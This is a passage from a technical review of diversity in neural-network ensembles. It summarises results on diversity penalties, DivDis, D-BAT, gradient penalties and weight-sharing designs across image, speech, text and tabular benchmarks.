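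Large networks seem to make many predictions that diversity can barely improve. An ordinary ensemble of ResNet 50 networks made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct, so more than half of its predictions had almost nothing to gain from diversity. Abe and colleagues could not tell whether size matters in itself or only because larger networks make more of these confident, correct predictions.

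### Squared error and softer targets

If the penalty hurts accuracy because confident predictions are already near their upper limit, removing that limit should reduce the damage. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large networks to classify CIFAR photographs with squared error instead of cross-entropy. The networks' outputs then had no upper limit, so one member could overshoot the target while another fell short. Pushing the members apart improved 12 of the 16 ensembles, and stronger penalties brought larger improvements.

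This evidence comes from only sixteen ensembles, and Abe and colleagues had to merge the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 because this kind of training works poorly with many classes. Even so, it is probably the best evidence for their explanation. The networks were WideResNets and DenseNets. The penalty harmed these same designs under cross-entropy, so low capacity cannot explain why they benefited here.

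Label smoothing, a weaker test, trains the network to be slightly less than completely certain. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.91 instead of 1. Abe and colleagues expected the penalty to do less harm here, and the drop in performance was indeed smaller, but ensembles still got worse as the penalty grew. This is roughly what one should expect, because a target of 0.91 leaves little room above it. If one member's probability falls to 0.80, another would have to rise to an impossible 1.02 to keep their average at 0.91. Abe and colleagues suggest trying stronger smoothing or other ways of making networks less confident.

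### Training members to agree

Abe and colleagues also reversed the penalties, so that training pulled the members' predictions together. This made 56% of 82 small-network ensembles worse, left 40% about the same and improved 4%. But 74% of 149 large-network ensembles did as well as ordinary ones or better, and the ResNet 18 ensemble with the lowest test loss on CIFAR-10 was trained with a reversed penalty.

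Confident, correct predictions explain why pulling ensemble members together does little harm, but not why it would help. Abe and colleagues suggest that it substitutes for making the members larger. According to recent theory, once a network has more than enough capacity to fit its training data, enlarging it further mainly reduces its variance. Pulling the members together might reduce their variance in a similar way, but Abe and colleagues did not test this idea.

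Zhang, Povey and Khudanpur had already used such a penalty for speech recognition in 2015, in *A Diversity-Penalizing Ensemble Training Method for Deep Learning*. They trained four networks to imitate the average of their predictions and then used only one, because running all four takes four times as much computation. Each network's loss included the KL divergence between the average prediction and its own. The weight on this term grew from 0.1 to 4 during training, because the average is a poor target until the networks have learned something.

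The table gives the percentage of words that the systems got wrong on recordings of TED talks. Each method is shown at the network size that suited it best.

| Training | Single networks | All four together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.8% to 17.9% | 17.4% |
| Trained to agree | 17.3% to 17.5% | 17.2% |

One network trained to agree was about as good as four independent ones. Combining all four still helped, but by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, because the networks had become so similar. Part of the improvement might come from size, since the agreeing networks had 2.3 million weights and the independent ones 1.5 million. But independent networks with 2.3 million weights did worse, with an error of 18.2%, which suggests that the penalty stopped the larger networks from fitting noise in the training data. With 1.2 or 1.5 million weights, the penalty lowered the error by only 0.2 or 0.3 points.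 This is consistent with Abe and colleagues' finding that larger networks are better suited to being trained to agree.

### Rare classes

Diversity might still help when some classes have very few examples, because different members could specialise in different classes. Many methods for such long-tailed data rely on this idea. *VICAL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Each ensemble had three members, which shared their first layers.

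The first experiments made the members specialise without a penalty, by shifting one member's training towards common classes and another's towards rare ones. The members' errors became less alike, but the ensemble did not improve. In one comparison, it classified 49.9% of test images correctly with both the strongest specialisation and none.

They then added a penalty of the same form as the diversity gap for averaged scores and varied its weight in both directions. At a setting roughly comparable to β = 0.6, the members became much less accurate individually, but the ensemble lost only a little accuracy because averaging compensated for most of the loss. A developer who looked only at the ensemble's accuracy could easily miss how weak the members had become, which would matter to anyone who planned to use them separately or drop some of them later.

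Making the members more similar improved both their individual accuracy and the ensemble's. Across all settings, ensembles whose members made more similar errors tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.76. This is strong evidence against the penalty, though it comes from one data set and one small network design.

Zhu and colleagues then built a training method based on agreement. Training each member to give consistent answers to altered copies of the same image raises the ensemble's accuracy from 55.6% to 57.8%, without any link between the members. Training the members to match the ensemble's average on a low-resolution copy raises it to 58.6%. The final step stops a member from imitating the ensemble on images that the member gets right and the ensemble gets wrong, which brings accuracy to 59.1%.

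Those images make up only about 2% of the total, but when Zhu and colleagues trained the members to match the ensemble on them alone, accuracy fell to 53.2%, well below its level with no matching. Much like a diversity penalty, then, matching does harm when it acts on the wrong predictions. With matching, however, a training program can easily find these cases because it has the correct labels.

Zhu and colleagues credit their results to lower variance, as Abe and colleagues had proposed, but their own measurements only partly support this. When trained on many different subsets of the data, their method had a variance of 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the same ensemble without its two agreement steps. But bias fell too, from 0.42 to 0.39, so the method also removed errors that the members made consistently. Most of the accuracy gain also came from making each member more consistent with itself,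 which is weak evidence about whether members should agree with one another.

### When people disagree about the label

All the results so far assume that each input has one correct answer, which is not true for some tasks. Whether a post is offensive depends partly on who reads it, and if six in ten annotators say that it is, the best prediction may be a probability of 0.6. Members can then differ by predicting above and below this target. If one predicts 0.4 and the other 0.8, their average is 0.6, although each has a higher loss than a member that predicts 0.6.

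Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, studied four collections of text that several people had labelled for misogyny, abuse, hate speech or offensiveness. They trained the members first, froze them, and then learned only how many to use and how much weight to give each. Favouring diversity therefore could not make any individual member worse, but it could still harm the ensemble by giving too much weight to a poor member that disagreed with the rest.

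The diversity term used by Cui and colleagues measures the weighted average difference between pairs of members' predictions. Its sign determines whether training rewards or penalises this difference. When they trained members both to be accurate and to match the annotators' opinions closely, rewarding disagreement lowered cross-entropy by an average of 0.099 over the four collections, while penalising it raised cross-entropy by 0.011. Accuracy hardly changed, with gains of 0.4 and 0.2 points. When they trained only for a close match, both signs helped, and penalising disagreement helped more.

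The results for individual collections were just as mixed. Cui and colleagues compared the two signs under three versions of the training loss on each collection, and rewarding disagreement gave the lower cross-entropy in seven of the twelve comparisons. On posts about Brexit, where non-hateful posts outnumber hateful ones by about ten to one, the better sign depended on the version of the loss. With one version, cross-entropy was 0.66 when training rewarded disagreement and 0.37 when training penalised it. With another, rewarding disagreement did better, at 0.35 against 0.45. That test set has only 168 posts, so a few confident mistakes could account for much of the difference.

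One objection to diversity therefore doesn't apply when labels are subjective, but diversity still isn't reliably useful. Members may disagree because the annotators did, or because one class has so few examples that some members never learned it properly. The diversity term treats both kinds of disagreement alike. Cui and colleagues choose the sign for each task by testing on held-out data.

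## Asking for disagreement only where labels do not settle the answer

Several methods try to avoid the conflict between diversity and accuracy by training members to agree on labelled examples and disagree only on other inputs. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network that recognises the animal and a network that recognises the ground both get every label right. They differ only on unusual photographs, such as one of a cow in the desert, and the training labels do not settle which is right.

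### Simplicity bias

Independent training rarely produces both of these networks, since neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their training data. This tendency, called simplicity bias, often helps because simple rules tend to carry over to new data, but it can also make every member of an ensemble rely on the same cue.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a data set called MNIST-CIFAR to study this. Each image has a handwritten digit on top and a photograph underneath. In one class a zero sits above a car, and in the other a one sits above a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. Four large network designs all reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the digits with random ones cut accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, while shuffling the photographs hardly changed it. The networks had not used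 the photographs, although one of the four designs reached 95.4% when it trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues predict the labels better. In a synthetic data set, Shah and colleagues combined a simple cue that could predict 95% of the labels with complex cues that could each predict all of them. Small networks used only the simple cue and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Without that cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

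Ensembles of independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because every member relied on the same simple cue. Their different random starting weights changed only which errors they made.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data, where features are easy to define. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports the same reliance on digits in a version with all ten classes, but the pairing is still artificial. Hospital data provide a more natural case. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain used to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain and then miss the condition in untreated patients.

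### DivDis

DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, looks for several rules that fit the same labels. It uses one network with a shared encoder and two or more heads. Besides the labelled training data, it needs unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the model.

1. Every head classifies a batch of labelled images, and the training program computes its cross-entropy.
2. Every head also classifies a batch of unlabelled images. For each pair of heads, the program multiplies their probabilities image by image and averages the results, which gives a table of how often each combination of answers occurs.
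3. From this table, the program computes the mutual information between the two heads' answers. With only a few classes this is simple arithmetic, so DivDis needs no discriminator.
4. The program compares each head's average prediction with the expected class proportions. Otherwise a head could bring its mutual information to zero by giving the same answer for every unlabelled image.
5. The network updates its weights to lower the total

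loss = Σᵢ cross-entropyᵢ + a × Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ;ŷⱼ) + b × Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)),

where ŷᵢ is the answer of head i on the unlabelled images, p(y) is the expected class proportions, and a and b are weights.

Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over plain disagreement because one head could disagree with another by reversing its answers while using the same cue. Reversed answers share as much information as identical ones, so the penalty is equally high for both.

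DivDis cannot exempt the information its heads share about the label from its penalty, as DICE does, because its extra images have no labels. With two equally common classes, the penalty is highest when both heads are right on every image, so it favors having at most one fully accurate head.

DivDis finds that head in a second stage. It ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, has a person label the top few (16 in most of the experiments) and keeps the head that does best on them. The result is a single classifier, so training several members is a way to search for a good rule, with no need to average their predictions.

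On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues used unlabelled images in which digits and photographs were unrelated, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the photograph. DivDis reached over 75% accuracy, while ordinary training and two methods designed for misleading cues stayed at 50%. Picking the right head took only one label when the image was well chosen, but 32 when images were chosen at random.

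They also tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, every waterbird in the training set had a water background and every landbird had a land background. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method, with two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
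| Independent ensemble | 34.8% |
| Independent ensemble, then picking the better member with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row matters most because it rules out the extra labels as the explanation. Labels can select a good member only if training has produced one.

Results on other datasets were weaker. On chest X-rays, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and barely changed it for patients with one. Lee and colleagues had balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half of the diseased lungs had a drain, which a hospital could do only if someone already suspected that the drains were a problem. On one set of celebrity faces, where high cheekbones perfectly predicted wavy hair in training, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training.

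### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way and usually finds the simplest rule. The second then trains on

cross-entropy on labelled inputs + α × average of −ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂) over unlabelled inputs,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for one of two classes and α is the weight on disagreement. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the two predictions differ. If the first network gives a class 0.9 and the second also gives it 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20. With more than two classes, the method compares one network's preferred class with all the other classes combined.

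Pagliardini and colleagues call the method D-BAT. They advise against training both networks at once, because that tended to produce two needlessly complex rules and miss the simplest rule, which may be correct. Their penalty works one input at a time, whereas estimating mutual information requires a reasonably large batch.

The table shows test accuracy for the better of two networks. In the first two rows, the lower picture determines the correct answer and the digit is random. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, some with tumours, and its test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images.

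| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The better of the two networks was chosen using labelled validation data. For the digit images, the digits in those data were random too, so the choice again relied on labels that could be used to distinguish the rules. On photographs of household and office objects in 65 categories, D-BAT made no clear difference to the performance of a single network.

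Averaging can also work. On Camelyon17, the average of two D-BAT networks gave 91.9% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the average of two independently trained networks. The D-BAT average was slightly worse than the better D-BAT network alone, which is unsurprising because training pushed the other network away from it.

D-BAT was only slightly less accurate on familiar data. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four on five CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five classes as unlabelled data. The D-BAT ensemble reached 91.2% accuracy and the independent one 92%. On images from CIFAR-100, most of D-BAT's predictions had a confidence below 0.7, while many of the independent ensemble's were above 0.9. A user who needs warning of unfamiliar inputs could reasonably accept the loss of 0.8 points of accuracy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses a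 similar loss function to detect a change in the data, training classifiers to fit labelled examples and disagree on samples that may have shifted.

### What the unlabelled data must contain

DivDis and D-BAT favour different amounts of disagreement, and the right amount depends on the unlabelled data. Suppose one member already classifies MNIST-CIFAR images by the digit, and the second should learn to classify them by the photograph. The table shows how the correct second member would compare with the first on three unlabelled sets, each with equal numbers of cars and trucks.

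| Unlabelled images | Inputs on which the members disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Only new pairings (zero with truck, one with car) | 100% | 1 bit |
| All four pairings equally often | 50% | 0 |
| Only the pairings from training | 0% | 1 bit |

In the first row, where only new pairings occur, the correct second member has the lowest D-BAT penalty, but DivDis penalises it as heavily as a copy of the first member. In the second row, where all four pairings occur, the correct second member has the lowest DivDis penalty. A member that reversed the digit rule would have a lower D-BAT penalty there, but it would contradict the training labels.

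*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proved this pattern for a simple two-dimensional problem and confirmed it on MNIST-CIFAR. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy outside its best case, and adjusting the penalty's weight or adding members did not make up the loss. Both methods fell to chance as the unlabelled images came to contain only the pairings from training. If every cow in the unlabelled photographs stands on grass, for example, disagreement on those photographs cannot separate the animal from the ground.

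The results are especially sobering because Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone could always pick the best member. They suggest estimating how often the misleading cue is right in the unlabelled data and choosing or mixing the penalties accordingly. This is reasonable for a known cue such as a drain, but hard to do when nobody knows which cue is misleading.

Even suitable unlabelled data do not guarantee a useful rule. Suppose the unlabelled set consists of two photographs, both of trucks, and three members answer "car, truck", "truck, car" and "car, car". Every pair of members disagrees on at least half of the photographs, yet no member does better than chance. Benoit and colleagues proved that this can happen with sets of any size, even when there are nearly twice as many members as photographs.

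In practice, the network's design and earlier training make it more likely to learn some rules than others. On Waterbirds and on the 65 object categories, switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding members did not close the gap. With a network that was not the best choice, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.1% with either two or five members.

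Benoit and colleagues also built two unlabelled sets to accompany the same labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple layered network and 56.7% using a ResNet 18. With the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. The ranking reversed because the two networks learn different rules first, and D-BAT needs unlabelled examples on which the first rule is wrong.

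### When the members are already right

The result is worse when the unlabelled images have a clear correct answer and the first member already gives it. If that member is right on 95% of images from two classes, a second member that always disagrees is right on only 5%. Under the DivDis penalty, two heads with balanced, independent answers agree on half of the images, so if one is right on 95%, the other is right on between 45% and 55%. Disagreement then conflicts with accuracy as much as it does on labelled images, but the training program can't detect the conflict without labels.

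Pagliardini and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend a small weight when the unlabelled data resemble the training data. They chose α = 0.0001 for Waterbirds and 0.000001 for Camelyon17. At the Camelyon17 weight, the penalty can influence training only on inputs where the labelled examples barely constrain the model's predictions. The 13-point gain on Camelyon17 is therefore somewhat hard to explain, and it comes from three training runs.

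Developers can limit the harm from training members to disagree by selecting one member afterwards. If the first D-BAT network was right, they can keep it and discard the second. Developers who average the members' predictions don't have this option, so they need a reason to believe that the members disagree where the answer is in doubt.

### When no suitable data exist

Developers who lack unlabelled data from the intended setting can use images from elsewhere, as in the last column of the D-BAT table. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* also applies a penalty to out-of-distribution samples. But a network may learn to tell these images apart from the training images. In the car-and-truck experiment, the images from elsewhere showed other things, such as frogs and cats. A second network could follow the digit on images of vehicles and reverse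 the digit rule on images of animals. It would then fit every training label and disagree with the first network on every unlabelled image without learning to distinguish a car from a truck. Pagliardini and colleagues warn of such shortcuts, which may be one reason accuracy was only 58.0% in that experiment.

They also tried creating unlabelled inputs by altering training examples until the two networks disagreed. This worked for points on a plane but not for images, because tiny, meaningless changes to an image are enough to make deep networks disagree.

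Another approach needs no extra inputs. The input gradient of a network lists how much its score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Two members can give the same score for a training image while their gradients point in different directions, in which case their predictions will differ as inputs move away from that image. Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, train on

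members' cross-entropy + w × average of cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ),

where ∇fᵢ is the input gradient of member i. The squared cosine is 0 when two gradients are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line.

Suppose the training inputs are the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with positive and negative labels respectively. One member could use the first coordinate as its score, and another could use the second. Both members classify the training points correctly, and their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. They give opposite answers at the new point (1, −1). If both members used the average of the two coordinates, they would fit the labels equally well, but the penalty would be at its maximum.

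Ross and colleagues reported better results on shifted data and with few training examples. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) used a related penalty so that adversarial examples that fool one member would be less likely to fool the others. They reported greater robustness against attackers who have no access to the ensemble and create their adversarial examples on a substitute model.

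Later tests used stronger attacks, which targeted the whole ensemble directly and searched for longer. Gradient penalties gave much less protection against these attacks than the first results suggested, and sometimes almost none.

Part of the reason is geometric. If two members' gradients have the same length and are at right angles, an attacker can lower both scores at once by moving the input diagonally between them. The change needs to be only √2, or about 1.4, times as large as the one that produces the same drop in two identical members. For five such members, the factor is √5, or about 2.2. These figures hold only for small changes, because the gradients may be quite different a short distance from the original input.

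Two members can also have gradients at right angles and still rely on the same cue. In MNIST-CIFAR, one member could recognise a one by its dark or bright centre, and another could recognise a zero by the sides of its ring. Their gradients could be at right angles because they use different pixels, but both members would still depend on the digit. Pagliardini and colleagues tested a similar penalty, from Teney and colleagues, on pairs of digits with two heads. It either lowered accuracy or did little to improve use of the harder digit.

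Lee and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with DivDis on collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label. On collages 16 pixels wide, the best of 16 networks trained with the gradient penalty recognised house numbers with 86.3% accuracy and CIFAR photographs with 60.8%. DivDis with four heads reached 75.1% and 53.4%. On collages 32 pixels wide, the gradient penalty fell to chance on both, while DivDis still reached 73.0% and 52.7%. DivDis had the advantage of unlabelled collages in which the four images were unrelated, but it still barely learned to use the CIFAR photographs.

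More recent work considers more than input gradients. On MNIST-CIFAR, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* uses a projection during training to make networks learn from the photographs. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) returns to adversarial attacks and finds that making a network smoother, so that small changes to the input change its output less, protects it on its own. But an alteration that fools one smooth network is more likely to fool another, which cancels some of the benefit in an ensemble. The proposed remedy, LOTOS, trains the corresponding layers of each pair of members to respond most strongly to different directions in their inputs.

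## How far chance differences go without a penalty

A penalty is worth the lost accuracy only if it makes members differ more than they already do. Separate networks with different random starts already differ a good deal, and mixing network designs adds a little more difference. Members that share most of their weights may hardly differ, so a penalty could add more there.

### Random starts and data order

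In *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), Lion, Noci and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-20s that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. The table shows how much this helped. The last column is for five networks that shared the early part of their training.

| Data set | Average member | Five separate networks | Five networks with a shared early start |
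|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01% | 94.43% | 94.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44% | 78.15% | 75.92% |
| TinyImageNet | 55.36% | 62.85% | 59.83% |

On CIFAR-100, chance differences alone make the ensemble 4.7 points more accurate than its average member. DICE, tested on the same data set with slightly deeper networks, added about half a point over independent training.

Random starts have this effect because the loss of a neural network has many separate low regions, called basins. Training moves the weights downhill from wherever they begin, so networks with different starting weights usually end up in different basins. These networks are about equally accurate but make partly different mistakes. Lion and colleagues cite Fort and colleagues (2019) for this explanation, which is the common one for the success of deep ensembles.

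Averaging the weights of several networks tests whether they share a basin, because the averaged network still works if they do. When Lion and colleagues took random weighted averages of five separately trained CIFAR-100 networks, the resulting networks were on average 68 points less accurate than the original ones.

However, two networks can have very different weights and still make the same predictions. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights a great deal but leaves every prediction the same. Two networks could therefore be in different basins, and combining them could still bring no improvement.

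The last column of the table better shows what separate basins contribute. Earlier work had found that the first few passes through the data often determine which basin a network ends up in. Lion and colleagues trained one network that far, made five copies and trained each copy further with its own data order, using as much computation in total as training five separate networks. The copies stayed in the same basin, and averaging their weights changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. If the copies were individually about as accurate as the separate networks, data order alone provided about four fifths of the ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10, but only about half on CIFAR-100.

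Lion and colleagues also trained networks within one basin to imitate the members of a finished deep ensemble, and these networks recovered much of the missing accuracy. A single basin therefore seems to contain networks that differ enough from one another, though ordinary training does not find them unless it imitates networks from other basins.

### Why resampling the data rarely helps

Bagging usually makes deep ensembles worse, even though it should add to these differences by giving each network its own sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this, and Abe and colleagues cite Nixon and colleagues (2020) for the same conclusion.

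Resampling is worthwhile for decision trees, even though each sample leaves out some examples, because a standard tree-building program gives the same tree each time it runs on the same data, and resampling makes the trees differ. Networks already differ because of their random starts. Resampling can add only the variety that random starts have not supplied, and each network still has to train without the examples its sample leaves out.

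Breiman's condition is that bagging suits models whose predictions change a lot when the data change. Abe and colleagues suggest that large networks may be too stable to meet it, though they did not test the idea.

### Mixing network designs

A developer can also combine networks of different designs. This need not make any member worse, since each trains independently and the developer can choose designs of similar accuracy. Abe and colleagues tested such combinations using 304 already trained networks, separately from their 574 ensembles trained with penalties. The networks covered 31 designs for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet, and many also differed in how they had been trained.

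The researchers built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet. Each had four networks drawn at random from the same performance band, so its members performed similarly. For comparison, they formed 22 ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet in which every member had the same design and training procedure.

When the members had the same average loss, mixed ensembles generally had a lower loss than ensembles of copies of one design, so their diversity gap was larger. The evidence for this is much stronger for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, which had only three ensembles of copies.

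Weak designs such as AlexNet and VGG 11 disagreed a great deal, whereas strong ones such as ResNet 152 and DenseNet 161 gave very similar predictions despite their different designs. The ensembles with the lowest losses were made up of the strongest members, which had very little diversity. This was also true on CINIC-10, a related set of photographs from another source, and on corrupted ImageNet photographs, where one might have expected diversity to matter more.

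Suppose four mixed networks have an average loss of 0.90 and a diversity gap of 0.15, so their ensemble loss is 0.75. Four stronger networks with an average loss of 0.75 and a gap of 0.06 would reach 0.69. To match them, the weaker group would need a gap of 0.21, which is 40% larger, without losing any individual accuracy. Abe and colleagues call this an opportunity cost. Choosing varied members does no harm in itself, but a developer may gain more by choosing stronger ones.

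This does not count against mixing designs that are equally strong. Nor does the pool show what happens when one weak but unusual network joins three strong ones, because Abe and colleagues only combined networks of similar performance. What it does show is that a developer who can afford either a better design or a more varied set of designs should usually take the better one. (Language models from different developers raise further questions, since they also differ in their training data.)

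### Members that share layers

Five separate networks need five times the storage and computation of one. Many ensembles reduce this by sharing weights between members, but members that share more weights have fewer ways to differ. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* tests whether a diversity penalty becomes more useful as sharing increases. It compares three designs, each with five members based on a ResNet-20.

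One design has five separate networks. TreeNet uses the same early layers for all members and gives each its own later layers. BatchEnsemble shares nearly all weights, and each member has two short lists of numbers per layer that rescale the rows and columns of a common weight matrix. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds 1,024 numbers of its own.

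The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The "noise" penalty rewards members for producing score vectors that point in different directions on images of random pixels. The "wrong-class" penalty is known as adaptive diversity promoting.

| Design | Accuracy, no penalty | Corrupted images: accuracy, no penalty | Corrupted images: accuracy, noise penalty | Calibration error, no penalty | Calibration error, wrong-class penalty |
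|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 93.6% | 54.3% | 57.9% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| TreeNet | 91.9% | 52.3% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 90.5% | 51.2% | 54.5% | 9.7% | 3.2% |

Without a penalty, accuracy is about three points lower in the design whose members share the most than in the one whose members share the least, and calibration is much worse. Adding the wrong-class penalty harms the calibration of separate networks but cuts BatchEnsemble's calibration error by two thirds. This is what one would expect if separate networks already differ enough by chance and BatchEnsemble's members differ too little.

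The pattern differs for accuracy on corrupted images. The noise penalty raised it most for separate networks, by 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for TreeNet and 3.3 for BatchEnsemble. With this penalty, BatchEnsemble matched unpenalised separate networks on corrupted images but was still about three points behind on the original ones. The evidence that a penalty helps more when members share parameters therefore comes mainly from calibration. DICE adds slight support, since its gain was a little larger for branches than for separate networks.

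The same study tried a penalty that pushed the members' weights towards right angles with one another. It did not help separate networks or TreeNet, where members can rearrange their weights without changing what they compute. In BatchEnsemble, it improved calibration on corrupted images about as much as the wrong-class penalty did, probably because members with so few parameters of their own have little room for such rearrangements.

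Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) took sharing further in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*. They trained a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses to save energy, to classify satellite images. They then replaced its final classifier with five small heads and froze the rest. The heads start from different random weights, but they all receive identical features and learn the same labels, so they may end up computing nearly the same function. Anumasa and colleagues call this diversity collapse.

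To prevent it, they train the heads to classify clear images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies, measuring disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They tested several alterations on five separately trained networks and chose blur because it made the networks disagree strongly while leaving the broad layout of the scene intact.

With three frozen networks of five heads each, the disagreement term hardly affected accuracy. It fell from 98.4% to 98.3% with one network design and stayed at 98.5% with another. The next table shows the area under the ROC curve for detecting aerial photographs from a different collection.

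| Network design | Three networks, ordinary heads | Three networks, heads trained to disagree | Five separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer | 95.1% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| ResNet19 | 91.3% | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The heads trained to disagree did better than five separate networks, despite having about 38% fewer weights. However, Anumasa and colleagues infer collapse from weaker detection and do not directly measure how similar the ordinary heads are. The improvement may also come partly from training the ensemble to be less confident on images that lack detail, since the averaged prediction becomes less confident when the heads disagree about blurred images. Training the heads to make less confident predictions on blurred images, without training them to disagree, could separate the two effects.

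### Setting the amount of sharing during training

*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* uses a temperature, τ, to control how widely members share each feature. Each member multiplies every feature in the network's normalisation layers by its own importance for that feature, a number between 0 and 1. A feature whose importance is near 0 has almost no effect on that member's output.

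For each feature, the method divides its importance in each member by τ and applies softmax to get shares. The penalty is the sum of the logarithms of these shares. It is highest when all members use the feature equally, so training favors ensembles in which only some members use it.

Suppose an ensemble has two members. If both have an importance of 0.5, each has a share of one half and the penalty is −1.39 at any temperature. If one has an importance of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the penalty is −1.47 at τ = 1, −1.73 at τ = 0.5 and −6.00 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature therefore rewards unequal use much more strongly.

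Changing the temperature changed diversity as intended, and members with less similar importances also gave less similar predictions. The effect on accuracy can be small. With four members based on a ResNet-50, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 80.8% at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, while calibration error was 1.6% at τ = 0.1 and 2.2% at τ = 0.5.

The penalty's contribution to accuracy is harder to determine. Changing its overall weight from 0.0001 to 0.1 moved accuracy by less than a point, which makes tuning easy, but that range does not include zero, so it does not show the effect of removing the penalty. FiLM-Ensemble, the closest design without a penalty, reached 80.6% with the same kind of network, 0.2 points below the method with the penalty. The two also differ in other ways, so even this small gap may not come from the penalty.

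The study also compares the shared network with Packed Ensembles, which divide one network into smaller ones that share nothing. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 as the number of members grows, with τ = 0.5 for the shared network.

| Members | Shared network with temperature penalty | Packed Ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| 4 | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 8 | 81.5% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.6% | 74.9% |

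With 16 members, each part of the divided network is too small to classify well, and averaging cannot make up for it. The members' disagreement still helps detect unfamiliar images. Packed Ensembles achieved an area under the ROC curve of 84.2% on this task, against 80.0% for the shared network.

The shared network has that weakness because its members can disagree about how much a feature matters but cannot learn different features. This restriction matters less on corrupted photographs, where the usual features are still present. At the highest level of corruption, four members based on a WideResNet reached 52.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 6.5%, against 49.0% and 16.7% for four separate networks. On photographs of unfamiliar things, all the members may lack a suitable feature. When the method started from a network pretrained on a large set of photographs, it detected unfamiliar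 images close to ImageNet's classes slightly less well than a single network did.

### Diversity from structure and starting values

Penalties are not the only way to control diversity in a shared network. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoMETab*, do it through the form of each member's weights and the values from which training starts. Their ensembles work on tables of data, and each member learns from its own loss with no penalty. Member k has the weight matrix

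Wₖ = W ⊙ (1 + AₖBₖᵀ),

where W is shared, ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and Aₖ and Bₖ are narrow matrices that belong to the member. Their width r, the rank, limits how complicated the member's departure from W can be. Their random starting values have a standard deviation σ, which sets how far apart the members begin.

The table shows how ensembles of 32 members change as σ rises with r fixed at 16. Disagreement is the share of test examples on which two members give different answers. The first data set is about particle collisions and the second is about people's incomes. The last two columns are for Californian house prices, where spread is the spread term in the Krogh–Vedelsby identity and error is the root mean squared error.

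| σ | Collisions: disagreement | Collisions: accuracy | Income: disagreement | Income: accuracy | Houses: spread | Houses: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 72.0% | 0.9% | 86.4% | 0.001 | 0.474 |
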